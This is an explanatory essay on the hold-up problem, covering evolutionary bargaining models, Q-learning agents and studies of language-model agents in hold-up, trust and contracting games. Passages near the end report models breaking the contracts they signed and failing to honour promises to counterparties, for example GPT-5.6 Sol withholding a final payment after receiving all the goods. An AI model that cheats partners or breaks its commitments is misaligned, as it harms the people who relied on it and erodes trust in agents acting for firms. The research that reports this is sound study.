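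For example, suppose two productive agents create 20 together, one productive and one unproductive agent create 15, and two unproductive agents create 10. Becoming productive adds 5 to the total, but under an equal split the investor receives only 2.5 of it. In the long run, agents invest only if the cost is below 2.5, although the pair would gain from any investment that costs less than 5. The usual hold-up problem therefore remains even when the population learns its own bargaining custom.

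Competition can help in this model. If talks fail, an agent can take its investment to a new partner in the next period, with some loss from the delay. A productive agent then gets more than half when it meets an unproductive one, so investing becomes more attractive. But if the loss from waiting is small and investments are worth much more together, a productive agent may prefer to wait for a productive partner. Dawid and MacLeod found that no stable custom can develop in that case.

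### When leaving means investing again

In Robles (2023), in *Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining*, agents can also find a new partner after failed talks, but they lose their investment and have to pay for another. The threat of leaving is therefore more expensive for the party with the larger investment. If both invest, the seller's share tends towards:

v/2 + ρ × (C_B − C_S) / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here v is the total they create, C_S and C_B are the seller's and buyer's investment costs, and ρ is the discount factor for the next period, when an agent whose talks have failed meets a new partner.

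Suppose investments of 20 by the seller and 10 by the buyer create 100 together, while either investment alone creates 22. Myopic agents split the 100 equally. At a discount factor of 0.5, the seller gets 45, because it now gives some weight to the cost of starting again. At 0.8 the formula gives 30, but the seller would not keep investing for that share. It could get up to 22 by letting the buyer invest alone, so it needs 22 + 20 = 42 to keep investing. Patience lowers the larger investor's share from 50 to 42, even though both parties are equally patient.

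Robles found that underinvestment in the model is caused by the temptation to let the partner invest alone, not by this weaker bargaining position. Suppose either investment alone creates 75 instead of 22. Both parties should still invest, since that gives a joint profit of 70, compared with 65 if only the buyer invests. But an agent can hope for almost 75 by not investing, which is more than the joint profit when both invest. The long-run outcomes then include some in which at least one side does not invest.

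### Where the models part ways

| Model | Bargaining rule | Who can invest | Long-run investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tröger; Ellingsen and Robles | Demand game | One party | Efficient |
| Ellingsen and Robles | Ultimatum game, the partner makes the offer | One party | Almost any level |
| Dawid and MacLeod, 2001 | Demand game | Both | Generally inefficient, with no stable custom |
| Dawid and MacLeod, later paper | Demand game, and investment sometimes fails | Both | Often too low |
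| Robles | Demand game, and leaving means investing again | Both | Efficient if the gain from joint investment is large enough |

Dawid and MacLeod disagree with Robles about the effect of changing partners because they make different assumptions about what happens to the investment. An investor has a better alternative to the current deal if it can take the investment to the next partner than if it has to pay again. Robles also considered cases in between, such as an investment with an even chance of remaining useful with the next partner. The disadvantage of having to pay again then halves, and the seller in the example gets 47.5 at a discount factor of 0.5.

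The models also rely on what agents expect after an investment they have never seen. Tröger, and Ellingsen and Robles, assumed that agents learn about each investment level separately, so they infer nothing about one level from experience with another. Kolm doubted that people learn this way and assumed instead that agents expect a partner to claim the same amount of money whatever the investment. Each party then expects to keep all of any additional return, so their claims conflict when investment changes. Even so, Kolm found that efficient investment can last when one party invests, and in a considerable range of cases when both do, although the division does not favour the investor.

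### Learning to invest and to bargain together

Mitsch trained agents to invest under an imposed division of the return, while Zheng and colleagues trained agents to divide a sum that required no investment. The population models include both decisions, but their agents calculate best replies instead of learning from rewards alone. None of these works shows whether Q-learning agents that make both decisions would underinvest.

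The efficient result in the demand game may not carry over to agents that must also learn how to divide the return. It depends on expectations that drift while nobody invests, until they happen to favour an investor. A Q-learning agent with a table of estimates changes an estimate only after it has been in that situation, so the buyer's estimates for adapted units would not change while the seller does not adapt. If the seller explores in 1 per cent of rounds and then chooses at random whether to adapt, it adapts in about 0.5 per cent of rounds. The buyer could use those few rounds to learn that a low price works. In an agent that uses a neural network, estimates for unfamiliar situations can shift as it learns from familiar ones, though not necessarily in the investor's favour.

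A seller might also learn to stop investing before the buyer has learned to pay, because an investor loses its whole investment whenever the talks fail. Zheng and colleagues' agents needed about 60,000 rounds before nearly every round ended in a deal, and Mitsch's divisions learned for only 1,000. To test this, a researcher could first train both agents to bargain over adapted and unadapted units, and only then let the seller choose whether to adapt. If investment were higher than when the agents learned everything at once, early bargaining failures would be part of the cause of underinvestment.

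Patience could also matter in a way that Mitsch's fixed shares rule out. Suppose a seller adapts the unit in every round and refuses any price below 15. It loses 8 each time the buyer offers less, and earns 7 a round once the buyer agrees to pay 15. If the seller could instead sell unadapted units for 1, holding out through as many as four low offers is worthwhile with a discount factor of 0.9, but holding out through even one is not worthwhile with a discount factor below 0.6. This strategy depends on the seller's patience, whereas a buyer's promise to pay a good price in every deal depends on the buyer's patience. An experiment that trains one patient agent with one myopic agent, and then swaps their roles, could separate the two effects.

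## Language-model agents in a one-shot hold-up game

Agents built on large language models have played the full hold-up game, including the bargaining. They underinvested almost exactly as theory predicts, in a single deal with no earlier rounds to learn from.

### Reasoning instead of trial and error

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, but that training ends before the game begins. The model reads the rules in a prompt, reasons about them and makes its move. Mitsch's Q-learning divisions, by contrast, were not given the rules and learned over 1,000 rounds what each investment earned. A language model also has no discount factor for a programmer to set in the game, so any weight it gives to later rewards comes from its training or the prompt.

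Language-model agents and reinforcement learners can behave quite differently in the same game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve language models with people and with a simple trial-and-error learner of the kind Roth and Erev proposed. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, people cooperate 20 to 50 per cent of the time. The learner cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds, while every language model either cooperated far more than people do or never cooperated.

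### Five contracts and 96 business cases

Yao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play the game in which a seller can spend 8 to raise a unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22. The prompt gave each agent the name of the firm it represented, an instruction to maximise that firm's profit, and the full rules. Each agent saw the other's moves but not its reasons.

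The 96 business cases covered 32 industries at three sites each. Half used the original amounts and half used triple those amounts, and the prompts came in two wordings. Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to another copy of itself, for a total of 288 games under each contract.

| Contract | Prediction | Games in which the seller adapted the unit |
|---|---|---|
| None; the buyer makes a single offer | No investment | 0 of 288 |
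| None, but the prompt mentions 15 as a common, non-binding price | No investment | 0 of 288 |
| Fixed price of 15 | No investment | 0 of 288 (no buyer signed) |
| Option to buy at 15, with no renegotiation | Investment | 288 of 288 |
| Renegotiable option to buy at 15 | No investment | 0 of 288 |

The renegotiable option had raised investment among people from 41.5 to 67.2 per cent, but it made no difference among the language-model agents. One Opus seller wrote that the buyer would do better to ignore the option and offer about 0, which the seller would accept. It concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

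The 288 games present the same problem in different business settings, so they are not 288 independent tests. They show that the result does not depend on the setting. To see how much a model's answers vary by chance, the researchers replayed four of the cases five more times. Every decision to adapt matched the original.

### What a buyer would have paid

No seller adapted its unit without the strict option, so the games didn't show how a buyer would treat a seller that did. Yao and colleagues tested this directly with new buyer agents, telling half of them that the seller had adapted the unit. None offered more than 1 for the adapted unit, and none exercised the renegotiable option.

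Buyers occasionally made more generous offers when their conversation still included their earlier agreement to take part. In these conversations, Opus buyers offered at least the cost of adapting in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option, while Sol buyers never did. On average, adapting would have raised the offer by at most 1.43, so the sellers correctly predicted that adapting would lose them money.

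The researchers also told new seller agents that they had already adapted the unit and that the buyer was offering either half the cost or 1. All 768 accepted. One Opus seller noted that in a one-time deal "rejecting buys no future leverage". Hoppe and Schmitz attributed the human result to a feeling of entitlement to the contract price, but these agents showed no sign of that feeling.

The one faint exception came when the prompt asked for a decision without a written reason. Opus sellers then rejected 21 of 65 offers of 0 under the renegotiable option, but only 2 of 96 without a contract. The contract price may have had some influence, but a seller loses nothing by rejecting 0, and a buyer can avoid these rejections by offering 1.

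### Changing the prompt and the model

An instruction to maximise profit might produce textbook behaviour by itself, and so might rules that spell out every payoff. Yao and colleagues changed these features and several others:

| Change | Adapted under the strict option | Adapted where theory predicts no investment |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to maximise profit | 192 of 192 | 0 of 384 |
| Rules in plain language, without payoff formulas | 384 of 384 | 0 of 768 |
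| No statement that the deal is one-off | 320 of 320 | 0 of 640 |
| No request for a written reason | 192 of 192 | 0 of 384 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash plays against Sol | 192 of 192 | 1 of 576 |
| Opus plays against itself | 96 of 96 | 0 of 192 |

Across the main games and all the variants, two of the 5,194 sellers who reached the decision in a game where theory predicts no investment adapted the unit. A DeepSeek seller expected the buyer to pay the full 22, and an Opus seller expected the buyer to exercise the renegotiable option. Both buyers offered almost nothing, and both sellers accepted.

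Removing the statement that the deal was one-off is a weak test of how the prospect of future dealings affects the agents, because the prompt then didn't mention any and the agents didn't assume there would be any. The result doesn't show what they would do if told they would meet again.

### Prices that defeat a rule of thumb

A model could have made the same choices by memorising that an option protects the investment unless the parties can renegotiate, or by adapting whenever a strict option's price exceeded the cost. To rule this out, Yao and colleagues drew new values and option prices for which such rules give the wrong answer.

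In one case, adapting costs 9 and raises the unit's value from 24 to 58, and the option price is 17. The price is well above the cost, but the buyer would pay 17 for the unadapted unit too, so the seller would spend 9 and gain nothing. In another, adapting costs 30 and raises the value from 17 to 63, with an option price of 21. The buyer would buy only the adapted unit, but the seller would lose 9 on the sale. The researchers also tried prices above the adapted unit's value, so that the buyer would never buy.

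Only one of the 185 sellers that faced such a choice adapted, an Opus seller that expected the parties to renegotiate an excessive price even though the contract ruled this out. When the researchers set a price that covered the cost and fell between the unadapted and adapted values, every seller adapted.

The sharpest test reversed the predictions by letting the seller name the final price. Without a contract, all 192 sellers adapted the unit, asked for 21 or 22, and got it. With a renegotiable option at 15, which the buyer could use to avoid paying 22, none of the 192 adapted the unit, and they sold the ordinary one for 9 or 10. The agents were evidently not just reluctant to invest without a contract, since in this test the contract stopped them from investing.

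### Looking ahead and investing less

A seller that ignored everything after its own move would also have left the unit alone, because it would see a cost of 8 and no benefit. The choices under different contracts make it possible to tell this kind of short-sightedness from foresight:

| How the seller decides | No contract | Strict option | Renegotiable option | No contract, seller names the price |
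|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the immediate cost | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Compares the cost of 8 with the added value of 12 | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| Works out what the buyer will pay | Leaves it | Adapts | Leaves it | Adapts |
| Opus and Sol: sellers that adapted | 0 of 288 | 288 of 288 | 0 of 288 | 192 of 192 |

Opus and Sol were willing to spend 8 when they expected to get it back later. Their underinvestment came from anticipating the bargaining rather than from myopia. Consistent with this, the sellers estimated that adapting would raise their revenue by 15 under the strict option, but by less than 0.3 on average under the other contracts that they could sign or enter without a guaranteed price. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, so the models' responses to new prices are stronger evidence than their explanations.

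In this game, more foresight makes the pair worse off. A seller that noticed the added value but overlooked the bargaining would adapt the unit. The two parties would then make 14 together instead of 10, though the seller would lose 7.

Foresight, which means predicting what the partner will do, is also different from patience, which means caring about later rewards. Mitsch's patient divisions cared about later rounds but had no model of their partner. The language-model sellers could predict the buyer's offer, but making them more patient would change nothing because they had only one deal, with payment following almost at once.

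A myopic Q-learner facing an equal split also ends up leaving the unit alone, but only after taking losses from trying the alternative. Opus didn't need trial and error because its prompt included the information the theory assumes: the unit's value to the buyer in both conditions, the order of moves, and the buyer's lack of any obligation. An agent that has to guess what its customer's filters are worth may not reach the same answer by reasoning.

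### One offer, no conversation, few models

Real buyers and sellers usually exchange more than one offer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models bargain over supply contracts for several rounds, with some information private. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of 9,840 negotiations, but took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The delay reduced the surplus by between 21 and 34 per cent of the first-best level, depending on how heavily the researchers discounted later rounds.

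More rounds could give a seller more bargaining power, but delay on that scale would reduce the return on its investment. If the delay shrank the value of adapted and unadapted units by the same proportion, the gain from adapting in the 8, 10 and 22 example would fall from 12 to between 9.5 and 7.9. A gain of 7.9 is less than the cost of 8, so adapting would no longer be worthwhile even for the buyer and seller jointly.

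Yao and colleagues' agents also could not talk freely before the seller decided. Human buyers in Stockholm kept every explicit promise that a seller relied on, but language models keep their promises less consistently. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares, where each could promise to pay for some of the other's moves. On average, the models failed to honour 32 per cent of these promises when they came due, though some had run out of the chips they needed. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model.

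Given that spread, the results may also depend on which models played. The main results come from Opus and Sol, and DeepSeek played only in the basic games. Other models do risk money in a one-off deal. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model could send part of $10 to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. The open model OLMo sent $2.30 on average. After further training on descriptions of people as helpful, it sent $3.40, and after training on unflattering descriptions, it sent $1.10. A model that sends money to strangers as readily as OLMo might adapt the unit without a contract and lose money to a buyer like Sol.

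### Does it help to meet again?

Repetition changes what language models do in games that resemble hold-up. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in a trust game. Each player earns 10 if the investor invests and the trustee shares the return. If the trustee keeps everything, it earns 20 and the investor earns nothing. If neither cooperates, each earns 4.

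In a single round, the models averaged 4.56, close to the result with no cooperation. When the same two players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds, the average rose to 9.31. This is roughly consistent with the theory of repeated games, since a trigger strategy can sustain cooperation here if the probability of another round is at least 0.625. When partners changed every round and each player could see only its new partner's record, the average was 8.00.

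It's less clear whether models respond to small changes in the probability of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues found that raising this probability from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference to cooperation between fixed partners. The models may still have taken the future into account, since by the same trigger-strategy calculation any probability above 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tried probabilities from 0.70 to 0.95 in a repeated trust game, and most models did best at about 0.925. Raising the probability further helped some models and hurt others, which the trigger-strategy calculation does not explain.

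*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the closest counterpart to Mitsch's change of discount factor. Its agents took turns deciding whether to give up some of their own payoff to give a stranger a larger benefit, and never met the same stranger twice. In some runs, the recipient could then tell everyone how the donor had behaved. With a discount factor of 0.99, the four reasoning models never helped without this gossip, but helped in 69 to 100 per cent of rounds with it. Lower discount factors generally reduced cooperation, and when the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip.

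Mitsch's patient divisions may have invested heavily because their estimates settled slowly, but this cannot explain the language models' response, since the models had no such estimates to update. In their written reflections, the models weighed the discount factor against the benefit of a good reputation. However, helping a stranger differs from investing in one partner and then bargaining with it.

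The discount factor of a firm's agent depends partly on how the firm runs it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models an agent that earns a bonus after good work, and argues that an agent with no memory or continuing identity has no future for the bonus to affect. Letting the agent keep its memory and account raises its effective discount factor. An agent that works for its firm's profit, as Opus and Sol did, may not need a future of its own. It could protect the firm's reputation to benefit whichever copy handles the next deal, if the other side can recognise the firm and look up what it did.

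None of these studies repeats the 8, 10 and 22 game. Anyone who does will have to choose the price and the punishment carefully, because a badly chosen price could be mistaken for a failure of repetition. Suppose the buyer promises to pay 15, and the seller threatens to stop adapting if the buyer breaks its word. The buyer earns 7 a round by paying 15, but 9 a round by buying unadapted units for 1, so the threat fails however patient the buyer is. The same threat works at a promised price of 10 if the next deal has a weight of at least 0.75. At 15, the seller would have to threaten to stop dealing with the buyer altogether, which works if the weight is at least two thirds.

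### Agreements that someone enforces

Language models seem to avoid contracts that rely on trust. In a contracting game that Kirshner, Pan and Wu designed in 2025, the models mostly chose enforceable incentive contracts, whereas people often chose bonuses that depended on the other side's goodwill. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the models' choices came closer to the theoretical prediction when they deliberated more.

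In Wyse and colleagues' board game, the models' joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum when they could negotiate contracts that a program enforced by carrying them out. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time, up from 61 per cent. Contracts written in ordinary language and interpreted by another model did worse than no contract, at 46 per cent. The players relied too much on these contracts and made too few of the further trades they needed.

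Signing an agreement achieves much less if nobody enforces it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash supply contracts to carry out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Each model's partner was a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract without provocation in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. They were no more reliable when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

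GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically paid until it had received all the goods and then withheld the last payment. It kept to the contract in 83 per cent of its turns, which is about the same as paying five instalments out of six. In Pitchford and Snyder's theory of gradual investment, the whole arrangement unravels if the parties know which instalment is the last. Here only the last payment was lost, because the supplier was programmed to trust a customer that had paid so far.

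Telling the models that they would deal with the partner again, or forbidding them to break the contract first, reduced breaches to between 3 and 13 per cent. The models then earned less, because much of their earlier profit had come from cheating. A firm that judges its purchasing agent by profit alone might therefore remove the instruction that makes suppliers willing to invest.

Even enforceable contracts solve the hold-up problem only if they can cover the behaviour that matters. The program in the board game could detect which square a player had moved to, and the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues allowed, which raised the trust-game average to 8.67, paid players according to their actions. In the 8, 10 and 22 game, no court can tell whether the seller adapted the unit, and the strict option solves this problem only if the parties cannot agree on a new price later. The rules of Yao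 and colleagues' games prevented them from doing so. Two firms whose agents can send each other another message would need some other way to prevent a new agreement.
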